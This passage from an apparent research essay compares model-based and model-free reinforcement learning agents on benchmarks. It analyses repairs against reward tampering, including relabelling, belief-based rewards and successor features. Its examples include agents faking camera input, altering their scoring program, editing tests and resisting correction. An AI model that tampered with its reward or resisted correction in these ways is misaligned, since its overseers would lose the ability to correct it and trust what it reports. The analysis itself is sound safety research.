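A policy network can also retain the effects of old rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari games well when it chose moves from the policy network alone, which suggests that the network had learned much of what the search had found. If the reward rule changed, this network would direct the search towards actions that were good under the old one. With only 50 simulations per move, the search might hardly try the action that is now best. In DreamerV3, the policy alone chooses the agent's actions, so replacing the reward head doesn't change the agent's behaviour until the policy has trained again.

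### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to decode each predicted latent state into an observation and apply an explicit reward function to it. Dreamer already has a decoder, and adding one to MuZero need not harm its play. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained MuZero agents with and without decoders on five games. The decoder raised the agent's rating in 9×9 Go by 89 points. The agent's score fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout and rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pac-Man.

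The decoded images are a bigger problem than the effect on play. In the board games, the decoder placed the stones accurately for familiar positions. In Breakout, it failed to reproduce the ball even when decoding the current frame rather than a prediction. Paddles, ghosts and displayed scores blurred as the model predicted further ahead, and the images deteriorated noticeably beyond five steps, the prediction length used in training. They were also worse for situations from early in training, which the finished agent seldom encountered.

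A reward function that depends on the ball's position or the score would fail on these images. The ball covers very few pixels, so omitting it barely increases the decoder's training loss, even though the ball matters more than anything else in the game. A planner would also search for actions whose blurred images happen to score well, which is model exploitation again. Tampering is likely to lead to unfamiliar situations, where the decoder is least reliable. Decoding also adds computation at every simulated step, which planning in latent states was meant to avoid.

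Relabelling is cheaper when the agent acts. Designers keep the reward head but ignore the stored rewards. They run the current reward function on the stored observations and train the head on its output. In the example with the key, the function would look at an unsorted object and relabel each accident from 5 to 0. The head would then approximate what the current function says about a situation, and the planner could use it as quickly as before. (A similar step is possible for agents without a model.)

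MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, already does half of this. It reruns its search on old games with the latest networks to get fresh targets for the policy and the value, but it keeps the recorded rewards. To move it towards simulation optimisation, designers would have to recompute these rewards as well, including the ones that go into the value targets.

How hard relabelling is depends on the reward function. In Atari, MuZero stores 125,000 sequences of 200 steps, so a complete relabelling takes 25 million evaluations. This is easy if the function is a short program, but takes a lot of compute if it is a large network, and is impossible if a person has to judge each step. The designers must also have stored all of the function's inputs, and must keep the function where the agent can't alter it. If the agent has changed the function, relabelling will spread the change through all of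 its past data. The head also remains an approximation, and may give high scores to situations that the data don't cover.

Neither repair updates the value function or the policy, so both need retraining after every change to the reward function. An agent with a good world model can retrain them on simulated rollouts, without new real experience. Retraining still takes computation, and the designers have to decide what the agent should do in the meantime. The safest choice is to stop it. If the latent states have discarded information that the new rule depends on, as with the coloured glass, the world model also needs retraining, possibly on new data.

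Designers could avoid stale values by planning without a terminal value. The agent would add up the scores of its predicted steps and ignore everything after them. But to include 95 per cent of the weight in the return, a plan has to cover about 300 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 1,000 with 0.997. If a model misplaces half a percentage point of probability at each step, the real and predicted distributions might overlap by only 22 per cent after 300 steps. A shorter plan avoids this error but makes the agent short-sighted. That may be acceptable for a robot that is rewarded every few seconds, but not for one whose reward comes at the end of a long job.

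For most tasks, relabelling combined with retrained values looks like the most practical of these repairs. It keeps the fast parts of the agent, and most of the extra work happens during training. It doesn't give the theory's exact guarantee, because the agent uses a network that approximates the current reward function instead of the function itself.

### Rewards that read the agent's beliefs

Some recent planners have no reward head. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot controller that Assran and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, receives a picture of the desired result. Its model predicts the latent states that would follow from different actions, and the controller chooses actions that keep the distance between the predicted state and the picture's latent state small. This is a fixed rule applied to a prediction, as simulation optimisation requires. But if the robot could hold a copy of the picture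 in front of its camera, the distance would fall almost to zero.

Everitt and Hutter discuss a remedy that Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* for this kind of reward-input tampering. The reward function takes as its input the agent's belief about the state of the world instead of the latest observation. A robot that has just covered its own lens may see correctly filled bins but still believe they are empty, in which case it gets no reward for covering the lens.

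Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The agent sees only four squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds it can see in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a certain square. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear and it sees normally again. An agent that maximises received reward fills its view with fakes and then goes to the goal area.

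Because of that last rule, a model that has to predict future observations must predict what the agent will see once the fakes are gone, and storing the real diamonds' positions helps it do so. The belief state then contains those positions, and a reward function that reads them correctly gives no credit for the fakes. The observations are still useful as evidence about the world, but the agent no longer gains by making them look good.

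Everitt and Hutter show that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model, and so no reason to tamper with its belief state, if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. A TI-considering agent may have an incentive to preserve the model, for the same reason it preserves its reward function.

All of this requires the reward function to match the way the model encodes its belief state, and different models can encode the same belief differently. In Everitt and Hutter's example, one model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. In a neural network the belief state may consist of hundreds of unlabelled numbers, and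 the designers would have to update the reward function whenever further training changed what those numbers mean.

Everitt and Hutter cite the MuZero paper for the idea that a recurrent network's internal state can serve as a belief state. But MuZero is a poor candidate for belief-based rewards because it isn't trained to predict observations. The gridworld solution works because predicting observations requires the model to remember real diamonds. If fake diamonds earn the same received reward as real ones, MuZero's latent state may not distinguish them. Dreamer is a better candidate because it is trained to reconstruct its observations, but DreamerV3 learns from sequences of 64 steps. If a photograph covers the lens for longer than that, most of the sequences don't train the model to remember what is behind the photograph.

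Dreamer's decoder doesn't solve the problem either, because it reconstructs what the camera will show. When a photograph covers the lens, a perfect decoder outputs that photograph. The designers would need a different network to predict what is in the bins from the latent state. To train it, they could cover the lens themselves in some trials, check the bins by hand and use the results as labels.

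*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses the weakness of this approach, using the example of a vault where a diamond may be missing while the cameras still show it. A network that learns from human labels might report either what the model represents about the diamond or what a person would conclude from the camera images. The two reports agree whenever people label the data correctly, so the labels can't show which one the network has learned. The trials with a covered lens rule out the second kind of report only for tricks that the designers have thought of and can check.

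## How model-based and model-free agents compare in performance

On several standard tests, model-based agents now match or beat model-free ones, especially when real experience is scarce, though they usually need more computation. These results are good evidence that methods that learn a model and use it to choose or train actions can compete with model-free methods, but weaker evidence about simulation optimisation, because the strong model-based agents in these tests all learn to predict the reward they receive instead of using an explicit reward function.

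### Four meanings of competitive

Researchers can compare agents by final score, given as much experience and computation as each agent can use, or by how little computation or real experience an agent needs to reach a given score. They can also compare robustness. A robust agent works on new tasks with its settings unchanged, while other agents need an expert to tune them.

An agent can do better than another on one of these measures and worse on a different one. Suppose one method needs 5,000 attempts and 40 hours of computation to learn the sorting task, and another needs 50,000 attempts and 4 hours. If each attempt takes the arm ten seconds, the first method finishes in about 54 hours and the second in about 143. If the task runs instead in a simulator a thousand times faster than the arm, the attempts take only minutes, and the second method finishes in about a tenth of the time the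 first one needs.

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that a world model moves trial and error out of the real environment. It therefore helps most in tests that limit real steps and don't count computation. The advantage tends to shrink as real steps become plentiful. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) introduces a successor to the tree-searching EfficientZero and reports that the new agent's lead over other agents narrows as all of them get more data.

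### Atari with two hours of play

The most common test of learning from little experience is Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced along with a model-based agent called SimPLe. An agent is allowed 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so the agent gets 111 minutes of play per game, about as much practice as a professional human tester had. Researchers rescale the results so that random play scores 0 and the tester scores 1.

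An agent's overall score depends heavily on which average is used. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the human tester 30.5 and EfficientZero 414. On a scale where random play is 0 and the tester is 1, EfficientZero scores 14.3. That one game contributes 0.55 to its mean of 1.945 over 26 games. Such extremes do not distort the median, but the median depends on only the one or two games in the middle of the ranking. Many researchers therefore prefer the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of the runs pooled from all games.

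| Agent | Type | Median | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2020) | model-based | 0.144 | 0.443 | – |
| EfficientZero (2021) | model-based | 1.090 | 1.945 | 1.020 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | model-based | 0.490 | 1.120 | 0.490 |
| BBF (2023) | model-free | 0.917 | 2.247 | 1.045 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | model-based | 1.286 | 2.428 | – |
| Q-learning ensemble (2026) | model-free | 1.045 | 1.799 | 1.070 |

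The medians and means for the first five agents come from *EfficientZero V2*, and the IQM for EfficientZero comes from *MINT* (2026). The other figures come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which also presents the ensemble in the last row. Figures for the same agent vary a little between papers. For example, *NASDAQ* (2026) gives DreamerV3 a mean of 1.25 and an IQM of 0.54.

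DER, an existing model-free agent with new settings, then overtook SimPLe with a median of 0.189. In 2021, the model-based agent EfficientZero took a large lead with a median of 1.090, which is above human level. SPR, a strong model-free agent, had reached 0.415.

Model-free agents caught up in 2023, when *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, an agent built around a much larger network. Enlarging the network of the preceding agent, SR-SPR, had not worked on its own, because performance peaked at one to two times the usual width. BBF updates its network eight times per real step, compared with once every four steps for DQN. To limit overfitting to early experience, it also partly resets the network every 40,000 updates and penalises large weights. After each reset, it first learns from ten-step stretches of reward, which is fast but less accurate,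 then shortens them to three steps. BBF had about twice the IQM of SR-SPR for nearly the same computation.

BBF and EfficientZero score similarly, and which one leads depends on the type of average used. *MINT* reports a slight lead for BBF on the interquartile mean, 1.034 to 1.020, and a larger one on the mean, 2.232 to 1.945. EfficientZero leads on the median, 1.116 to 0.883. BBF clearly needs less computation. It takes about six hours per game on one graphics processor, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that EfficientZero takes at least four times as long.

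EfficientZero V2 put a model-based agent ahead again on both the median and the mean. It beat BBF in 16 of the 26 games, with a smaller network and fewer updates per real step. But its lead of 0.18 on the mean depends on Asterix, where it scored 61,810 and BBF scored 3,946. That difference adds 0.27 to the gap between their means, so BBF would have the higher mean without Asterix. The lead on the median, 1.286 to 0.917, is better evidence that EfficientZero V2 does well across many games.

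The 2026 ensemble has the highest IQM in the table, though its IQM is only 0.025 higher than BBF's. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* doesn't compare the ensemble with either version of EfficientZero. EfficientZero V2, which is model-based, has a higher median and mean than the ensemble.

In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF and averaged their value estimates. This raised the IQM from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. A single network of similar total size took 14 times as much and scored only 0.72. The researchers ran every agent with two updates per real step instead of eight to save computation, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table. Model-free agents can therefore need a lot of computation, and the amount rises as they are designed to learn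 more from the same experience.

World models also don't always need much computation to train. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained one model-based agent for all the Atari 100k games in about 3.5 hours per game on gaming graphics cards. The agent reached 110 per cent of the human score, compared with 114 per cent for STORM, an earlier world-model agent. Both scores are about half of BBF's mean.

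### Longer training and longer tasks

DreamerV3 looks weak on Atari 100k but much stronger with more play. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compared agents after 2.5 million steps, 25 times the Atari 100k budget. DreamerV3 had an IQM of 1.46, compared with 0.90 for the paper's own agent, ULD, and 0.61 for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The comparison didn't include BBF, so it doesn't show whether DreamerV3 overtakes the best model-free methods.

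At 200 million frames, or 500 times the Atari 100k budget, the differences depend on the game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) includes these final scores:

| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 |
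| Pitfall | 6,464 | 0 | −41 | −0.1 |

In Pong and Freeway, the model-free agents Rainbow and IQN and the model-based agent DreamerV3 all score close to the maximum, so there is little room for a model to improve the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, and only DreamerV3 scored of these three. But DreamerV3 failed at Pitfall, so a model isn't sufficient for such games. The paper's own agent, Wayfarer, scored about twice as much as DreamerV3 in Montezuma's Revenge by learning options, which are courses of action that last for many steps.

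Collecting a diamond in Minecraft is an even longer task, because a player must first gather wood, make tools, and mine stone and iron. DreamerV3, in the version that Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, was the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch without human recordings. Dreamer 4 later collected them after learning only from recordings of human play. To compare the two fairly, one would have to count the hours that people spent playing and decide whether an hour of skilled human play is worth the same as an hour of an agent's trial and error.

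### Robot control

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most useful comparison for robot control. They ran each agent for a million steps, ten times per task, on simulated bodies that had to balance, walk, run or manipulate objects. Five of the tasks come from Gym, 28 from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) and 14 from HumanoidBench. They ran the HumanoidBench tasks with and without the robot's hands. A Gym score of 1 equals the performance of TD3, an older model-free agent. The other scores are rewards divided by 1,000.

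| Agent | Plans when acting | Gym | DMC | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 10 hours |
| SimbaV2 | no | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 | – |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 45 hours |
| BMPC | yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 | – |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 53 hours |

MR.Q and SimbaV2 are model-free. BMPC is a descendant of TD-MPC2, and Chang and colleagues propose the MRS.Q agent. The training times are for one Gym task.

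TD-MPC2 scores far below both model-free agents on Gym and slightly below them on DMC, but beats them on HumanoidBench without hands. MRS.Q has the best score in three of the four columns, but takes five times as long to train as MR.Q. Its lead is largest with the hands attached, where the robot has many more joints to control. On HumanoidBench, the planners could choose a new action at every step, while MR.Q and SimbaV2 repeated each action once. However, MR.Q did slightly worse when it chose at every step, so this difference probably doesn't explain MRS.Q's lead over it.

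*EfficientZero V2* tested DreamerV3, which was not part of that comparison, on 20 DMC tasks with only 50,000 to 200,000 steps. When agents received exact measurements such as joint angles, DreamerV3 averaged 517 points out of 1,000, behind 552 for SAC, a model-free agent from 2018, and 741 for TD-MPC2. When agents received camera images, DreamerV3 averaged 499 and beat the model-free DrQ-v2, which averaged 410. EfficientZero V2 averaged 723 with measurements and 726 with images. Reconstructing its observations may have helped DreamerV3 more with images, which have to be compressed before they are useful for control, than with joint angles, which are already compact.

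Model-free agents have continued to improve. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) introduces DR.Q, which scored 15.5 per cent higher than SimbaV2 on the hard DMC tasks and 26.8 per cent higher than MR.Q on DMC tasks with images. Its baselines also include BRO, a model-free agent from 2024.

Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) make that year's strongest claim for a model-based agent in *EfficientTDMPC*. They extended BMPC by using four dynamics models instead of one and by averaging the planner's estimates over several planning depths. EfficientTDMPC matched BMPC's final performance on HumanoidBench and DMC with 57 per cent fewer real steps. Training took 47 minutes per 100,000 steps, compared with 45 for BMPC. Evers and colleagues also report that EfficientTDMPC learned from less experience than SimbaV2, DR.Q and BRC (a 2025 successor to BRO).

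The evidence that EfficientTDMPC outperforms BMPC is stronger than the evidence that it outperforms the model-free agents. EfficientTDMPC was tested on HumanoidBench with hands, but the SimbaV2 results were for the easier version without hands, and DR.Q's results were missing for four of the 14 tasks. The easier version favours SimbaV2, so EfficientTDMPC's lead over it is probably real. On DMC, all the agents were tested on the same tasks.

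### When planning helps and when it hurts

A planner can do badly even with a perfect model, because a good sequence of actions can be hard to find among many bad ones. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine trap it forever. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that stays on the chain. With sequences of ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. An agent that followed a correct value function would choose the right action at every step.

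Practical planners start from a learned policy's suggestions instead of searching at random, and they can score much higher than the policy alone. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 averages 657 points on DMC with its planner and 367 with only its policy network.

But when Chang and colleagues added the same planner to MR.Q, the agent performed worse on all 12 of the DMC tasks they examined in detail and on four of the five Gym tasks. On the half-cheetah task, its score fell by 8,395 points from about 12,900. MR.Q predicted the next state about as accurately as TD-MPC2, so model error could not explain why planning helped TD-MPC2 but harmed MR.Q.

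They traced the harm to the value function. Both agents train it to estimate what will happen if the policy network chooses the next action. But once a planner controls the robot, the real data come from the planner's actions, and the policy network's choices may never be tried. If the value function overrates those choices, nothing then corrects it. The planner also uses the value function to score the end of each plan, so it favours plans that end in overrated states. Training the value function on the planner's own choices would remove the mismatch, but at the usual settings it would require 256 extra searches per training update.

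MRS.Q combines MR.Q with the planner and a remedy that takes less compute. It trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, so a state gets a high value only if all ten estimates are high. With two value functions instead of ten, its Gym score falls by 0.63 and its score on HumanoidBench with hands falls by 0.40.

Since MR.Q and MRS.Q are otherwise so similar, comparing them gives a fairly direct measure of how much computation planning adds. Training MR.Q takes 10 hours, or 16 with ten value functions. MRS.Q takes 53 hours, so most of the extra time goes on planning. MRS.Q scores much higher than MR.Q with hands (0.58 against 0.31) but slightly lower on DMC (0.81 against 0.84). A designer with a fast simulator might reasonably choose MR.Q for the DMC tasks. With a real humanoid, 43 hours of extra computation would be a minor drawback compared with the wear on the machine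 from each of those million steps.

### Model-free agents that learn to predict

MR.Q, short for "model-based representations for Q-learning", is a model-free agent despite its name. It learns a compact representation of each situation and action from which it can predict the next latent state and the reward, then trains its value function on that representation. It uses the predictions only to learn which features of a situation matter, never to simulate a course of action.

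This kind of training is useful because reward is sparse. The sorting robot gets no reward until it drops an object, but it observes how the gripper and object move at every step. A network trained to predict these movements learns to represent them before it has seen much reward.

BBF benefits from the same idea. It includes the SPR objective, which trains the network to predict the latent states of future frames, and EfficientZero uses a similar objective. So both agents in the best-known comparison of a model-based and a model-free agent on Atari learned to predict. The main difference was that EfficientZero also searched through its predictions.

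Predictive training alone is not enough to match BBF on Atari 100k. In *NASDAQ*'s comparison, SPR, MR.Q and the paper's own predictive agent had IQMs of 0.41 to 0.43, less than half of BBF's. BBF's larger network, frequent updates and resets must account for much of its advantage.

For safety, agents like MR.Q and BBF should be grouped with model-free agents. They learn something about how their actions affect the world, but they choose each action by its estimated value and never score a predicted future. Changing MR.Q's reward function would leave its old value estimates in place, as with the Q-learner at the sorting table. MRS.Q shows that a designer can turn such an agent into a planner with few changes, because the predictive part already exists. That planner still relies on a learned reward head.

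### Performance without retuning

Choosing settings separately for each task can make an agent look better than it would in practice, because finding those settings takes extra trials. Rawat reports that TD-MPC2 handled 104 control tasks with a single configuration. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it one of the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and reliable deployment among the open problems.

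In Chang and colleagues' Gym tests, TD-MPC2 scored 11,188 on the half-cheetah, not far behind MR.Q's 12,939. On the humanoid it scored 297 to MR.Q's 10,223, and on a one-legged hopper it scored 267 to MR.Q's 2,692. Unlike the half-cheetah, the humanoid and the hopper can end an episode by falling. A configuration that works on more than a hundred tasks may therefore still fail on tasks with a feature that was rare among them.

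MRS.Q used the same settings for all its tasks, including those where an episode can end early. EfficientTDMPC comes close, but one setting depends on the task, because the agent penalises uncertain plans during policy updates only if the task can end early. Most tasks on real robots can end badly, so designers would presumably leave the penalty on.

### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models write code, browse websites and call software tools. A common model-free way to train them is to let the agent work in real software, check the result with a program, for instance by running a test suite, and use a policy gradient method to make successful actions more likely. A learned simulator would replace the software with a model that predicts what a website or tool would return.

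Real experience in this setting often takes little time or computation to collect. If a test suite runs in ten seconds on an ordinary processor, a large language model that predicts the result could easily use more computation, and its prediction might be wrong. Avoiding real steps then has little benefit. A simulator is more useful when real actions are slow, limited or hard to undo, such as placing orders on a live shopping site.

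Researchers would have to test a simulator-trained agent on the real software before calling it competitive, because it may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, as the Doom controller did. They would also have to compare it with a model-free agent that started from the same language model and had the same total computation, counting the computation used to train and run the simulator towards the simulator-trained agent's total. For the shopping site, the number of real orders placed during training would also matter.

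Whether the design resembles simulation optimisation depends on what the simulator predicts. A simulator that predicts the message "all tests passed" functions as a reward head. If it instead predicts the files the agent would leave behind, the trainer can run the original test suite on those files. The test suite is then an explicit reward function, and the agent gains nothing from planning to edit the tests.

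### The cost of an explicit reward function

None of the comparisons above measures how much performance an agent would lose if it had to score its simulations with an explicit reward function. EfficientZero V2, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, BMPC, EfficientTDMPC and MRS.Q all use learned reward predictions. PETS used a supplied reward function and was competitive with leading model-free agents in 2018, but newer agents have since outperformed those model-free agents.

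One drawback of decoding and scoring every predicted state would be the extra computation, which would depend heavily on the planner. TD-MPC2 tries 512 sequences of three actions and refines them six times, so it predicts 9,216 latent states for every action it takes, while EfficientZero V2 predicts 32. If each state took a millisecond to decode and score, and the agent handled the states one at a time, TD-MPC2 would need more than nine seconds per action and EfficientZero V2 about a thirtieth of a second. Parallel hardware would reduce both times, but the planner that examines fewer states would still have a large advantage.

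An explicit reward function could raise or lower scores. It would remove the errors of the reward head, which might improve planning. But it would also need accurate predictions of all its inputs, and small details such as the ball in Breakout are hard to decode.

Another difficulty is that changes that improve performance tend to reduce the role of predicted rewards. MRS.Q plans only three steps ahead because longer searches fail more often. EfficientTDMPC looks six steps ahead but averages over plans that stop after one to six steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, predicted rewards carry about 3.4 per cent of the weight in its estimate, hardly more than the 3 per cent in TD-MPC2. The rest comes from value functions, which MRS.Q trains on received rewards and EfficientTDMPC trains on its reward head's predictions. Replacing the reward head in either agent might therefore reduce performance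 only slightly, but it would also change little about what the agent pursues until the designers retrained the value functions. For MRS.Q, they would have to relabel the stored rewards first.

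## Separating prediction from evaluation without a simulator

In 2018, Everitt and Hutter left open whether a model-free agent could be a simulation optimiser. If it could, the performance difference between model-based and model-free methods would matter less for safety, because designers could choose whichever performed better. The obstacle was that a Q-value combines a prediction of what an action leads to with an evaluation of that outcome. Relabelling, successor features and forward-backward representations each separate the two without generating imagined trajectories. They differ in whether they score outcomes with the current reward function, whether they can assess outcomes the agent has never experienced, and how much performance they lose.

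### Scoring old experience again

Many model-free agents store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly. Each record holds a situation, an action, the reward received and the next situation. As with a reward head, designers can relabel these records with the current reward function before the agent learns its values from them.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) relabels stored experience for practical reasons, not for safety. The agent learns a reward function while it learns to act. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a network learns to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. If the network gives one clip a total of 2 and the other a total of 1, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that the teacher will prefer the first. The reward function changes after each round of comparisons, so the stored rewards soon come from several outdated versions,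 which can make learning unstable. Earlier researchers avoided this with methods that learn only from fresh experience and therefore need much more of it. *PEBBLE* keeps its old experience and recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward function changes.

With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. On a four-legged robot, relabelling alone improved learning considerably. The teacher in these tests was a program that always judged by the true reward, and the agent had no way to tamper, so the results cover only performance. They suggest that relabelling does little to slow learning or lower the final score.

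### What relabelling does to a tampered transition

Relabelling could also help with safety, as the example of the key on the scoring computer shows. Pressing the key makes the program output 5 for one step. Suppose the sorting robot has learned that gripping is worth 0.88 and has never pressed the key, so the entry for pressing is 0. With a correction size of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, one accidental press raises that entry to about 2.9, and the robot now prefers pressing to gripping. If it keeps pressing, the entry climbs towards 50, the value of receiving 5 at every step for ever.

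If the designers relabel the record from 5 to 0 before the robot learns from it, the entry for pressing the key settles at 0.9 × 0.88, or about 0.79. This is below 0.88 because pressing the key only wastes a step.

Relabelling fails if the change to the program lasts. Suppose the robot's elbow sets the program to output 100 at every step. If the designers relabel with the changed program, every record in the store gets a reward of 100, including those from years of sorting before the change. Dropping an object into either bin gives a reward of 100 and ends the attempt, while doing anything else keeps the rewards coming, up to a value of 1,000, so the robot learns never to drop anything. Without relabelling, the old records would have kept their correct rewards.

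A simulation optimiser has the same weakness. Designers can protect either agent by keeping a copy of the function where the agent can't reach it. They can also undo the damage by relabelling the store with the clean copy. But they have to decide which changes to the function are corrections that belong in the protected copy. If the teacher's comparisons train the function, as in PEBBLE, the agent might also influence the teacher. Methods such as decoupled approval address this problem.

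A protected copy doesn't help against the photograph over the lens, because relabelling scores the same false image again.

The learning rule also affects whether the agent resists correction. Q-learning values an action by assuming the agent will next take the action it currently estimates to be best, even if a change to the reward function will lead it to do something else. Everitt and Hutter suggest that Q-learning may therefore be naturally TI-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering. If they are right, a relabelled Q-learner would have no incentive to keep its owner away from the scoring program.

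Relabelling uses the current reward function, but the values must be retrained before a change to that function takes full effect. The main weakness of relabelling is with outcomes the agent has never experienced, because there is no record to relabel. A neural network will still produce a value for such an outcome, but it extrapolates that value from other experience, without the reward function being applied to the outcome itself.

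### Successor features

Retraining after every change is unnecessary if the agent learns something to which it can apply the new rule directly. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split the value function into one part that depends on the environment's dynamics and another that depends on the reward. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of two measurable features:

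r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂

For a fixed policy, let ψ₁(s, a) be the expected discounted total of the first feature after taking action a in state s, and ψ₂(s, a) the same for the second. The value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a)

The agent can learn ψ₁ and ψ₂ the way it would learn values, using a feature in place of the reward. The weights don't affect what it learns about a given policy, so designers can change them later.

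The reward in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld has this form. The features are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area, and the weights are their reward values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent has learned the following feature totals for three courses of action.

| Course of action | Diamonds | Rocks | Value if rocks count +1 and diamonds −1 | Value if diamonds count +1 and rocks −1 |
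|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather diamonds | 8 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Gather rocks | 0 | 12 | 12 | −12 |
| Make both values +1, then gather both | 7 | 10 | 3 | −3 |

While the function rewards rocks, the agent gathers rocks. When the user corrects the function, the agent multiplies the same totals by the new weights and switches to diamonds without any new experience. An agent that maximises received reward would choose the third course in both cases, because it would receive 7 + 10 = 17. The successor-feature agent rejects this course because it scores the result with the weights it has before tampering.

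This protection depends on where the weights come from. If the agent estimates them by fitting the features to the rewards it receives, the tampered steps will distort the estimates, so the designers need to read the weights from the reward function itself.

The totals for one policy also aren't enough to find the best behaviour under new weights. Barreto and colleagues therefore have the agent learn totals for several policies, then choose actions by comparing those totals under the current weights. They prove performance guarantees for the resulting policy that hold before the agent has learned anything on the new task. In their experiments with navigation and a simulated robotic arm, this approach did much better than the alternatives. But if none of the stored policies ever gathered diamonds, comparing their totals may not show the agent how to gather them well.

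The features limit what a new reward function can express. If the user wants at least one diamond in the goal area and doesn't care about more, no weight on the number of diamonds captures that. The agent needs a new feature, and to learn the totals for it, the agent needs new experience or at least another pass over its stored experience. If the current reward function fits the features, the method uses it exactly and immediately.

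### One representation for every reward function

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) try to avoid choosing features in advance. They start from the successor measure, which gives the expected discounted time a policy will spend in each situation after a given action. Multiplying the time in each situation by the reward there and adding up the results gives the action's value. In the sorting example, the entry of 0.88 for gripping a can becomes an expected discounted count of 0.88 correct drops, multiplied by a score of 1, which the designers can replace.

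A table of successor measures would be too large for most environments, so two networks approximate it. The forward network, F, describes where an action leads under a given policy, and the backward network, B, describes how a situation can be reached. Each outputs a list of d numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the approximate time spent in the situation, relative to how often it occurs in the data. The agent needs a policy for every reward function, so F also takes an input z, a list of d numbers that identifies the policy. During training, the program picks values of z at random and uses no rewards.

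When designers supply a reward function, the agent computes

z = average of r(s, a) × B(s, a) over its stored experience

and then always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. It does no planning and no further learning. Like relabelling, this applies the current reward function to old observations, so an altered function would produce the wrong z. Designers can also estimate z from received rewards, but then a record of a key press would count as 5 again.

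If training is perfect, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward function. Touati and Ollivier also bound the loss from imperfect training. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an average error of 0.01 in the relative times, the loss is at most 3 out of a possible 100. This level of accuracy is demanding because the times add up to 100, so an error of 0.01 is about one part in ten thousand.

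In a version of Ms. Pac-Man with 148 positions as possible goals, the best forward-backward agent matched a DQN agent trained specifically to reach goals. After training, it could also be given tasks that the DQN agent could not, such as reaching one position while avoiding others.

A limited d makes the agent lose part of the reward function. Touati and Ollivier point out that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0 and tends to blur local detail. In a maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal. This matters for safety because a designer may penalise one small, rare event, such as touching the scoring computer. The agent applies the current reward function to its data, but the penalty may almost vanish when the agent compresses the result into z.

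*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that this loss is unavoidable in large environments. An exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. The sorting robot has four states and three actions, so it needs a d of at least 12, but a robot with continuous movements needs an infinite d. For any smaller d, the errors in the predicted values are arbitrarily large for some reward functions.

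Training is also difficult because the policies depend on F, and F has to predict what those policies will do, so each changes as the other does. Zheng and colleagues tested this in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answer. After 100,000 training steps, the predictions and policies were still slightly wrong, although the errors should have disappeared in such a simple environment.

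Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. They compared it with other methods that accept a new reward function without retraining. These are average scores over four tasks for each simulated body, out of 1,000:

| Body | TD-JEPA (2025) | Forward-backward | One-step FB (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 316 | 400 | 379 |
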